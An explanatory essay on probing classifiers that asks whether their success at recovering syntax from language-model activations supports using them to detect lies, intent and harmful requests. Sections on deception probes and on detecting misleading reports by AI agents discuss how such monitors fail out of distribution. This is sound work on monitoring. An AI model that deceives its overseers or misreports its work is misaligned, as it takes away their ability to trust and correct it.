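# Does Success in Probing Syntax Show That Values and Intentions Can Be Probed?

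## What a probe is, and the argument from syntax

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, or of a language model's behaviour, from the numbers the model computes internally while processing the text. Researchers first used probes in the mid-2010s to study grammar. They wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict or translate words also represented parts of speech and sentence structure, and they found that it mostly did. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 147 probing studies of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and found that 85% reported recovering syntactic information.

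Safety researchers have since taken up the method to find out whether a model is lying, what it intends, and whether a user's request is harmful. A model's own words are poor evidence of whether it is lying, so researchers want a method that doesn't rely on them. Anthropic suggested in a 2024 post that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception, in which case a probe could detect the deception from the model's internal numbers. Some probes are already in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes against misuse that Google runs in user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Probes also need little extra computation, because they reuse numbers that the model has already computed.

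What a probe measures determines how much the success with grammar supports the hope that probes can also detect lies, intentions and harm.

### Layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of processing stages called layers. Llama-3.1-8B, which is often used in probing experiments, has 32 layers, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B has 80.

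Each layer adds something to each token's vector. Part of the addition comes from a component called attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the rest comes from a component that transforms each vector on its own. After any given layer, a token's vector is its starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this in full. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but the layers add different things to it in each sentence. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the vectors that leave the last layer.

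An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In current models it is typically thousands of numbers long, and a single number seldom has a meaning a person could name. A probe takes the whole vector as input.

### Training a linear probe

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. The comparison fits because probing doesn't change the model. Researchers freeze the model, record its activations, and train only the probe.

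*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the probing procedure. The researcher starts with labeled texts, for instance sentences in which a linguist has marked each word as a noun or a verb, then runs them through the model and saves the activation for each word at a chosen layer. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations and tests it on examples not used in training.

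Most probes are linear. Such a probe has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. With h for the activation, w for the list of weights and b for the constant, the score is

s = w·h + b

The logistic function turns this score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive scores give probabilities near 1, and large negative scores give probabilities near 0.

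Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the training set held two nouns and two verbs. Training starts with all weights at zero, so that every word gets a probability of 0.5. It then shifts the weights to make the correct labels more probable. Each example contributes its activation multiplied by the error, which is the label (1 for a noun, 0 for a verb) minus the current probability. The four contributions are

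0.5·(2, 1) + 0.5·(3, 0) − 0.5·(0, 2) − 0.5·(1, 3) = (2, −2)

A step of half that size gives w = (1, −1). The errors themselves add up to zero, so b stays at 0. After this single step the probe gets all four words right:

| Word | Activation h | Label | Score s | Probability of "noun" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | noun | 1 | 0.73 |
| tree | (3, 0) | noun | 3 | 0.95 |
| eat | (0, 2) | verb | −2 | 0.12 |
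| sing | (1, 3) | verb | −2 | 0.12 |

The probe has learned to subtract the second number from the first. The word "walk" in "a long walk" was not in the training set and has the activation (1, 1.5). Its score is −0.5 and its probability is 0.38, so the probe wrongly classifies it as a verb.

Only testing on held-out words can reveal a mistake like that, and such testing matters even more with real activations. A linear probe with thousands of weights can usually fit a few thousand training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a pattern that holds beyond those examples.

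The classifier needs to be simple because, as Alain and Bengio point out, a model's layers cannot add information about the input and can only rearrange or lose it. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the same image file printed as raw code. The code also contains the lion, but nobody could find it there quickly. Similarly, the bare text of a sentence already fixes its grammar, and a powerful enough classifier could learn to parse the sentence by itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) therefore argues for keeping probes shallow, since the success of a very flexible probe may reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. A linear probe has little such capacity, so when it succeeds, the model has probably put the property into an accessible form.

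Researchers call a property decodable when a probe can predict it from a model's activations, whether or not the model uses that property.

### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe for lies or harm is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

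Suppose a probe scores five held-out words, giving the three nouns 2.0, 1.2 and −0.4 and the two verbs 0.5 and −1.5. The noun scores higher in five of the six possible noun-verb pairs, all except the pair with the noun at −0.4 and the verb at 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that verbs tend to score higher than nouns.

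The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example rose by 10, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a probe that called everything above zero a noun would call all five words nouns. Using a probe as an alarm also requires choosing a threshold, and the AUROC doesn't show whether a good one exists or will stay good. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, for probes that detect harmful requests, a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another.

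A probe with a high AUROC can also produce mostly false alarms. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot misleading reports by AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Imagine 100,000 such reports, of which 100 are misleading, and a hypothetical probe that gives its highest scores to 2% of the honest reports, the next highest to all 100 misleading ones, and lower scores to the rest. Each misleading report outranks 98% of the honest ones, so the AUROC is 0.98. But any threshold low enough to catch even one misleading report also flags the roughly 2,000 honest reports that scored higher.

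### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar data

An in-distribution test uses held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, often a random fifth of the same dataset. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differs from the training data in source, topic, format or length.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one set of probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, where a bad answer could do real damage, using single messages written by another AI model. On held-out messages from the same collection, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.996. On real conversations of several turns between people and an assistant, no probe did better than 0.774. The drop was larger for their deception probes. Three of the five scored 1.000 on the first test, but none scored above 0.722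 on the second.

How much a probe's performance drops depends on how unfamiliar the new inputs are. Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, on topics such as geography and translation. When they tested these probes on arithmetic with the same sentence template, the best one's score fell only from 0.976 to 0.879. A change in length alone can hurt performance. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs performed badly when inputs changed from short to long.

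One likely cause of such drops is a nuisance attribute, a property that correlates with the target in the training data and that the probe may track instead. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's training pairs, the high-stakes message is about a dam that may fail and contains the words "Lives are at stake", while the low-stakes message is a request for ideas for a park. A probe for alarming vocabulary would separate these two as well as a probe for actual stakes. Held-out messages from the same collection are likely to share the pattern, so an in-distribution test cannot distinguish the two probes, but a test with a calmly worded question about a dangerous drug dose could.

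### The argument

The reasoning that leads from grammar to lie detection is seldom set out in full. Written as steps, it runs:

1. Probes recover syntax accurately.
2. This accuracy shows that the model represents syntax.
3. Models represent honesty, intent and harm in a similar way.
4. The labels for honesty, intent and harm are good enough to find that representation and to check it.
5. So probes can detect honesty, intent and harm.

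Premise 1 is well supported, although Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that journals' preference for positive results may inflate their 85% figure. The premise covers more than one kind of probe, though. A part-of-speech probe works like the noun and verb example, while the structural probe, the best-known tool for whole sentences, estimates distances between pairs of words.

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) states premise 2 as a conditional: if a syntactic probe performs well, "it is argued that that model implicitly encodes syntax". How much that establishes depends on what "represents" means. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that a probe is trained separately from the model it reads, so its accuracy shows a correlation but not whether the model uses the property to make its own predictions. Several later tests bear on this premise: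 probes trained on random labels, probes applied to nonsense sentences, and experiments that alter an activation to see whether the model's output changes.

Premise 3 is related to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers only some. If the strong version were true, premise 3 would follow almost immediately. But the evidence they survey favours the weak version, and there are known counterexamples to the strong one. On the weak version, success with syntax shows that syntax has a convenient representation, and every other concept needs its own evidence. Zou and colleagues (2023) looked for such evidence in *Representation Engineering*. They pointed to orderly structure that earlier work had found in networks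 for text, images and chess, then reported directions for honesty and power-seeking. Still, there is reason to expect grammar to be an easy case. It constrains the next word in practically every sentence, so training on word prediction constantly rewards a model for tracking it. It is much less obvious that training rewards a model for tracking its own honesty.

The first two premises don't support premise 4. A linguist's tags and the probe trained on them may both be excellent, but that doesn't make anyone's labels for deception better. Bajwa and Poesio, following an earlier design, took true statements, cut off the last few words, and placed before each one an instruction that the assistant was either honest or deceptive. The probe received only the activations for the shortened statement, which was word for word the same in both versions. The label therefore records which instruction the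 researchers gave. That it also records an intention to deceive is a further assumption, which the probe's score cannot confirm because it measures agreement with those same labels.

Much of the vocabulary of lie detection is meant to make labels like these more exact, so it bears on premise 4. A known falsehood is a statement the model asserts while representing it as false. Strategic deception is trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. On-policy text is text the model generated itself, rather than text someone wrote for it. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to show a behaviour, such as lying, so that they can study that behaviour. Annotators' errors and disagreements also bear on premise 4, as do nuisance attributes, which let a wrong concept fit the labels.

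### Two readings of the conclusion

"Probes can detect deception" may mean that some probe can decode information about deception at some layer. It may also mean that a particular probe, with its weights and threshold already fixed, detects deception reliably in the cases where it will be used. AUROC, false-alarm rates and out-of-distribution tests matter most for the second claim.

A property can be decodable even if a probe trained to detect it is not dependable. The activations may contain a direction for deception, but training on the available labels may find a different direction. The failure of one probe also does not show that a property is not decodable. Barez and colleagues list concluding "not encoded" from low accuracy among the improper uses of probing.

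A detector can also be useful when the full argument hasn't been established. Barez and colleagues observe that a safety filter has to flag danger, which it can do without any account of how the model produces it. On that view, whether the model uses the property matters much less for monitoring. But the filter then depends on a correlation, and somebody has to show that the correlation holds wherever the filter runs.

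An experiment in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which compared probes aimed at particular types of deception, bears on both readings. Many of the probes reached high AUROCs on some types, including hoaxes and forgery, and the paper suggests that these probes partly pick up a shared signal of deceptive intent. If so, deceptive intent is decodable, although a nuisance attribute common to the datasets would also produce high scores. The probe aimed at a given type was among the three best at detecting that type in only 8 of 16 cases, so it is hard to tell in advance which probe to trust for a given type.

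## How probes recover sentence structure

A probe that sorts single words into nouns and verbs leaves out most of grammar, which concerns how words fit together. In the sentence "The dog that chased the cats barks", a reader has to connect "barks" to "dog", five words back, rather than to "cats", the word right before it. To test whether a language model represents such connections, researchers need a label that covers the whole sentence, and they usually take it from a dependency tree.

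### Dependency trees

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, which linguists call its head. A subject depends on its verb, and "the" depends on its noun. One word, usually the main verb, has no head and is the root of the tree. The example sentence has these links:

| Word | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | dog | determiner |
| dog | barks | subject |
| that | chased | subject |
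| chased | dog | relative clause |
| the | cats | determiner |
| cats | chased | object |
| barks | none | root |

The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Dog" is one link from "barks", while "cats" is three links away, because the path runs from "cats" to "chased" to "dog" to "barks". "Dog" is therefore closer to the verb in the tree, even though "cats" is closer in the word order.

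*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method described below, illustrates why tracking such links helps a model predict words. In the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the chef is out of food, even though the sentence contains the string "the store was out of food". The story is therefore much more likely to continue with the chef stocking up on ingredients than with the store turning out to be empty.

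### The structural probe

Two words in a syntax tree are linked if the tree distance between them is 1, so the distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, except for which word in each link is the head. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) used this fact to turn a question about trees into a question about distances between activations.

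Distances between whole activations would not do, since an activation also reflects a word's meaning and much else. The structural probe therefore learns a matrix B, a grid of weights that turns each activation h into a new vector Bh. Each number in Bh is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, like the score of an ordinary linear probe without the constant. For words i and j, the predicted tree distance is

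d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

The probe predicts the distance between two words by subtracting one word's activation from the other's, multiplying the result by the matrix B, and adding up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts B to shrink the gap between predicted and true distances, averaged over all pairs of words in each training sentence. The probe uses the same B for every pair in every sentence.

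Suppose that activations had four numbers, that the first three carried the grammar of the example sentence, and that the fourth was high for animals. A suitable B would keep the first three numbers and drop the fourth:

| Word | Activation h | Bh |
|---|---|---|
| barks | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 6) | (1, 0, 0) |
| chased | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| cats | (1, 1, 1, 6) | (1, 1, 1) |

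In the original activations, "dog" is much closer to "cats" (a squared distance of 2) than to "barks" (17), because both nouns name animals. After multiplication by B, the squared distance is 1 between "dog" and "barks" and 3 between "cats" and "barks", matching their distances in the tree.

The example also shows why the formula uses the squared distance. Each link in the tree is a step in a new direction at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras the squares of the steps add up, and three links give a squared distance of exactly 3. The plain distance would be √3, or about 1.73. In *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, a dissertation that reprints the 2019 work, Hewitt (2024) gives this as the reason squared distance does better than plain distance. This explanation is incomplete because another standard measure of distance can also reproduce tree distances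 exactly, yet it does worse, and Hewitt considers the reason an open question.

The predicted distances are never whole numbers, so the researchers can't look for pairs at distance 1. Instead, they compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to link the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that the existing links already connect.

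Suppose the probe gets every distance in the example right except two, predicting 0.8 for "cats" and "barks" and 1.4 for "dog" and "barks". The procedure links "cats" to "barks" first, then adds the five correct links at distance 1. When it reaches "dog" and "barks", a path already joins them through "chased" and "cats", so it leaves that link out. The resulting tree has one wrong link, which implies that the cats bark rather than the dog.

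The score for such a tree is the UUAS (undirected unlabeled attachment score), the percentage of the true links that the predicted tree contains. "Undirected" and "unlabeled" mean that the score ignores which word is the head and what the relation is. The flawed tree has five of the six true links and scores 83%, so a tree can have a high UUAS and still be wrong about who did what. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, but the UUAS has no such fixed baseline, because a simple method's score depends on the language. In the example, linking each word to the next one would get three of the six links right.

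### The 2019 results

Hewitt and Manning tested two models that were then new, ELMo and BERT. ELMo is a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, while BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words. The sentences and their trees came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The probe's scores mean little without baselines, and Hewitt and Manning chose ones that contain useful information about words and their order but could not have learned to parse:

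| Source of the tree | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, before any context | 26.8 |
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9 |
| The same word vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7 |
| The same word vectors, passed through an untrained network layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

In the most telling comparison, ELMo's first layer scored 17 points higher than the untrained layer. The untrained layer has the same capacity to combine information from different words, but its weights are random, so the gap comes from what ELMo learned in training and not from the probe alone. The grammar could also be recovered from fairly short vectors. BERT-large's activations have 1,024 numbers, but letting B produce vectors longer than 64 or 128 numbers brought no further gain.

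A second version of the probe recovers the direction of the links. It learns a matrix B such that the squared length of Bh approximates a word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent. With BERT-large, this probe identified the root up to 90.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the untrained layer.

Hewitt and Manning concluded that entire syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of these models. That is a fair summary of the pattern, though a UUAS of 82.5% means the probe misses about one link in six, or three in a twenty-word sentence. In the blog post, as more plural nouns came between a subject and its verb, the recovered trees contained links no parser would make, such as one from "the" to a verb, but the subject and the verb stayed close.

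According to Hewitt, the main trends have since held up across a range of networks, and a probe trained on one language can recover syntax in others from a multilingual model's activations.

### From syntax to meaning

In the same year, *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) directly compared grammar and meaning. It introduced edge probing, which puts many kinds of linguistic annotation into one format. The probe receives the activations for one or two stretches of a sentence, such as "Mary" and "pushed", and predicts a label for the stretch or for the relation between the two. It never receives the activations for the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about other words must already be in the activations it gets. Unlike the structural probe, it isn't linear. It combines the activations in each stretch and passes them through a small two-layer network.

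Tenney and colleagues also trained the same probe on each model's word vectors before any context was added, as a baseline for how well the words alone predict the labels. The gain over this baseline measures what the model adds by processing the sentence. The table gives their results for ELMo as F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false labels and reach 100 when there are neither. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows each gain as a share of the largest possible gain.

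| Task | Example | Baseline | ELMo | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" is a noun | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% |
| Phrase type | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 50% |
| Dependency relation | "Atmosphere" is the subject in "Atmosphere is always fun" | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 69% |
| Core roles | who pushed whom in "Mary pushed John" | 73.6 | 92.6 | 19.0 | 72% |
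| Other roles | purpose or cause of an action | 75.4 | 84.1 | 8.8 | 36% |
| Type of name | "Disney" is an organisation | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 44% |
| Coreference | "it" refers to Disney | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 35% |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | whether Mary was aware of pushing John | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 24% |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | the same kind of attribute | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Hard pronouns | who "they" are in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy" | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | none |
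| Real-world relation | the pressure caused the burst | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% |

ELMo removed between half and three quarters of the baseline's errors on phrases, dependencies and core roles, which follow the grammar closely. It removed about a third of the errors on roles that depend more on meaning, and a quarter or less on proto-roles. On the hard pronouns, it did no better than the word vectors.

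Tenney and colleagues attribute one apparent exception, the large gain on real-world relations, partly to keywords, since a sentence with "caused" in it probably describes a cause and an effect. When they gave the baseline a plain list of the words in the sentence, it closed more than 70% of the gap to ELMo. BERT-large is a more serious exception. It scored 91.4 on coreference, almost 16 points above its own baseline, which is about as much as it gained on dependencies. It also scored 61.4 on the hard pronouns, give or take about 6 points. The contrast between syntax and meaning therefore depended partly on how good the model was, and it should be smaller still in today's much larger models.

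Proto-role scores hardly improved, however. On the second dataset, BERT-large scored only 2.5 points above its baseline. Proto-role labels include whether a participant in an event was aware of taking part. They are the closest labels in the set to intention, though they describe people in a text, not the model. Scores were in the mid-80s, but the word vectors alone did nearly as well. One example, "It endorsed the White House strategy", has awareness among its labels, and a verb like "endorse" implies awareness in nearly any sentence. A probe can do well on such labels by learning which verbs usually go with awareness, without any information about the particular case.

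So even within linguistics, probes were less successful with labels for meaning than with labels for grammar, though annotators had applied both to the same kinds of text. This counts against premise 3 of the argument from syntax, which requires treating success with syntax as evidence about concepts in general.

Edge probing also showed that much of the success in probing syntax comes from nearby words. A baseline that used only two words on either side reached 80% to 90% of ELMo's performance on dependencies, parts of speech and core roles, and matched it on phrase types. ELMo's advantage was in links between distant words. Its dependency score was only 7 points lower for words eight tokens further apart than for adjacent words, while the local baselines' scores fell rapidly with distance.

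### Relation types and larger models

ELMo and BERT are now old models. BERT-large has 340 million parameters, while researchers today routinely probe models with several billion. In this newer work, researchers have extended the structural probe and also found weaknesses in it.

The structural probe's distances are the same in both directions, so it produces the same kind of tree for "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", with both nouns linked directly to the verb. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) fixes this with the polar probe, which keeps those distances and adds a second training goal for the direction of the difference vector B(h_i − h_j) between each pair of linked words. Training pushes all subject links to point the same way, all object links to point the same way, and the two groups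 to lie at right angles to each other. Swapping the two linked words reverses the vector, so its direction shows which word is the head.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested how well the angle between two links indicated whether they were the same type. The AUROC was 0.95 for the polar probe and 0.74 for the structural probe. It was 0.80 for the raw activations without any probe, probably because nouns cluster together, and so do verbs. The polar probe performed at chance on a model with random weights.

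They also scored whole trees, counting a link as correct only if its type and direction were right too. On this stricter measure, the polar probe reached 70.2% with BERT-large but only 62.9% with Llama-2-7B and 60.6% with Mistral-7B, though both are about twenty times larger. BERT probably scored higher because it computes every activation from the whole sentence. Models that generate text, such as Llama and Mistral, use only the words so far, so their activation for "dog" cannot depend on a later "barks".

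In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared syntactic probe scores with behaviour in 32 models. Overall, the scores did not predict how often a model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a matching ungrammatical one, so they don't show that newer models have learned less grammar.

The barking dog sentence is a hard case for these probes. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) followed up on the polar probe in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, generating 80,000 sentences that varied one feature at a time. When adverbs put a subject three words away from its verb, the probes' accuracy on that link fell by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", where the wrong noun stands right before the verb, the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. It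 did worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so "The dog that chased the cat barks" might be harder than the version with "cats".

The probes still did far better than a baseline that used only word order, and the predictability of the words made little difference. This is consistent with a representation of structure, not just of which words tend to occur together. The bias toward neighbouring words probably comes partly from the training data, where most links join adjacent words. Closeness is therefore a nuisance attribute that affects the probe even though the labels were carefully annotated by hand. An average score over ordinary text hides this effect because ordinary text has the same bias.

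Other work examines where in the model the structure appears. *Derivational Probing* (2025) trains a structural probe at each layer, using a weighted mix of that layer and all earlier ones, and scores different parts of the tree separately. It computes an expected layer for each part, which is the average of the layer numbers weighted by how much the score improved at each layer. If the score for subject phrases rose by 20 points at layer 1 and by another 20 at layer 3, their expected layer would be 2. In BERT, small phrases such as subjects and objects emerged in lower layers than the links between the main verb and its dependents. In GPT-2, both emerged at about the same layers.

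The paper also connects this timing to errors in verb agreement. In sentences where the model gave the wrong verb form a higher probability, the main clause tended to form too early in BERT-base and too late in BERT-large. This part of the evidence is limited because BERT-base made only 16 such errors in 1,000 sentences and BERT-large made 17. The study also left out sentences with relative clauses, and its results may not carry over to large current models.

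The two most recent studies give the strongest reasons to think that probes pick up grammar and not just the labels they were trained on. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained structural probes on 13 recent models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then applied the probes to questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all three, "him" or "he" is one step from the last verb in the dependency tree, so a probe that only reproduced its training labels would give the same distance each time. But in all 13 models, at most layers, the distance was longer in questions like the second than in questions like the first, and shorter in questions like the third. A rival theory of grammar predicts this pattern. Because the wording also differs between the questions,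 Chen and Chin ran another test that kept the words the same but replaced the main verb's activations with those from another question. The shifts they predicted appeared in 8 of the 13 models.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, asked whether a single direction separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "These dogs likes to jump". They used a very simple probe, whose weights are the difference between the average activations of the grammatical sentences and those of the ungrammatical ones. The first training step in the noun and verb example pointed in this same direction. They fitted the probe on 1,600 sentences at a time, in 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters.

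The probe clearly separated the two kinds of sentence, and related properties such as plausibility could not fully account for the result. It also worked on kinds of grammatical error absent from its training data and, to some extent, on other languages. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes did badly on this sort of out-of-distribution test, which this much simpler probe passed.

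## What accuracy on syntax does and does not show

Researchers train a probe on thousands of labelled words or sentences, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from the labels rather than what the model learned about grammar. Even if the information comes from the model, it may be about meaning or word order rather than syntax, or the model may not use it. Premise 2 of the argument from syntax, that accurate probing shows that the model represents syntax, depends on ruling out these explanations.

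### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task keeps the same words, activations and set of possible labels, but assigns the labels at random. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly chose one of 45 tags for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising the tag for each word.

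Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For probes on ELMo's first layer, the results were:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags but was far better at memorising random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe provides stronger evidence, but it still learned 71.2% of the random tags, which is a lot for a probe that researchers choose for its simplicity.

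Hewitt and Liang also made a control task for dependency links, in which they randomly assigned each word a rule to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real links and 93.0% on random ones. The random links are easier in one respect, because there are only three rules, but the probe's accuracy on real links still shows very little about the model.

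Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe predict both kinds of tag.

One objection to that explanation is that accuracy on a control task depends partly on the model, even though control tasks are supposed to measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared probes on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. A linear probe got 48.8% of the random tags right on the trained model and 35.8% on the copy. When the probe was a small neural network, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. Low selectivity is therefore not always due to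 the probe.

The copy with random weights is a useful baseline. On real tags, the linear probe scored 89.6% with the trained model and 38.8% with the copy, while always guessing the most common tag would score 12.6%. Most of the probe's success therefore depended on what GPT-2 had learned. But the random-weights check and selectivity can rank methods differently. Li and colleagues also tested a method that trains a prefix of vectors to make GPT-2 output the tag itself. It scored 94.3% with the trained model and 13.1% with the copy, so the method seems to have learned almost nothing on its own, yet it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods.

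### Nonsense words

Neither check rules out that a probe is relying on meaning, because a trained model has learned about meaning as well as grammar. In "The dog that chased the cats barks", a probe could link "dog" to "barks" just because dogs bark.

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* removed most such clues. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell took sentences from English web text and replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the right endings. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. The barking dog sentence might become "The plimb that strooved the dacks glorps". The syntax tree stays the same, so a probe that relied only on grammar should do equally well on both versions.

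"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using representations from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Both probes predict the distances between words in a sentence's syntax tree. The structural probe is trained to get each distance right, while the perceptron probe is trained to get the final tree right.

With the perceptron probe, scores fell by an average of 15.4 UUAS points on the nonsense sentences. All three models still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than word vectors that encoded only each word's identity and position.

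The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 achieved by linking each word to the next.

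The drop shows that the probes had been using meaning, though not only meaning, since BERT still has a lead. How much of the drop is due to the models is less clear. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that the weakness may lie in the probes, and that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this. The models may also represent the grammar of invented words less well than that of real words, because invented words are unfamiliar. If so, the drop overstates how much the probes rely on meaning in ordinary text.

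They also point out that a tree contains little information if its links have no direction or type. Five words can form only 125 such trees, compared with just over a billion when the links have directions and the 36 relation types in their data. A probe that favours common tree shapes can therefore get many links right without much information about the particular sentence.

### Distance, depth and predictability

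In a 2025 study, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the distance between two words affected the probes much more than the words' predictability did. They measured predictability by surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave a word. A word with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of about 4.6, and one with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of about 0.7.

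In ordinary web text, accuracy was also lower for heads deeper in the tree. Ten links below the root, the probes did about as well as the raw activations without any probe. The researchers then trained a separate classifier to predict which links the polar probe would find, and distance and depth were more useful for this prediction than surprisal.

The small effect of predictability is compatible with the Jabberwocky result. Unlike an invented word, an unexpected word still has a familiar meaning and a usual grammatical role. A probe can depend on those without depending on how predictable the word was in its context.

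Distance and depth often increase together, so Diego-Simón and colleagues built sentences that separate them. In "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", every subject is next to its verb, and accuracy tended to fall with depth but recovered somewhat in the innermost clause. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are adjacent, while "mouse" and "moves" are far apart. Here accuracy rose with depth, so distance mattered more than depth.

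Besides the probes' training data, the study names two possible causes of such errors. The model may encode syntax in a curved shape that a linear probe distorts, or the model may get the structure wrong. In the second case, the model's own grammar should also be worse in the sentences where the probe fails.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues looked for such a connection by comparing 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence ending in "donates". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They also trained three kinds of syntax probe for each model.

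The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation between models in accuracy on the pairs, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The score of a probe that identifies each word's head explained none of it. Among the 13 grammatical phenomena in the benchmark, only anaphor agreement (whether a word like "himself" matches the noun it refers to) correlated significantly with any syntax probe. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that even this correlation means much, because the score of a control probe, trained to predict how similar two words are in meaning, correlated with accuracy on irregular word forms, where it had no obvious relevance.

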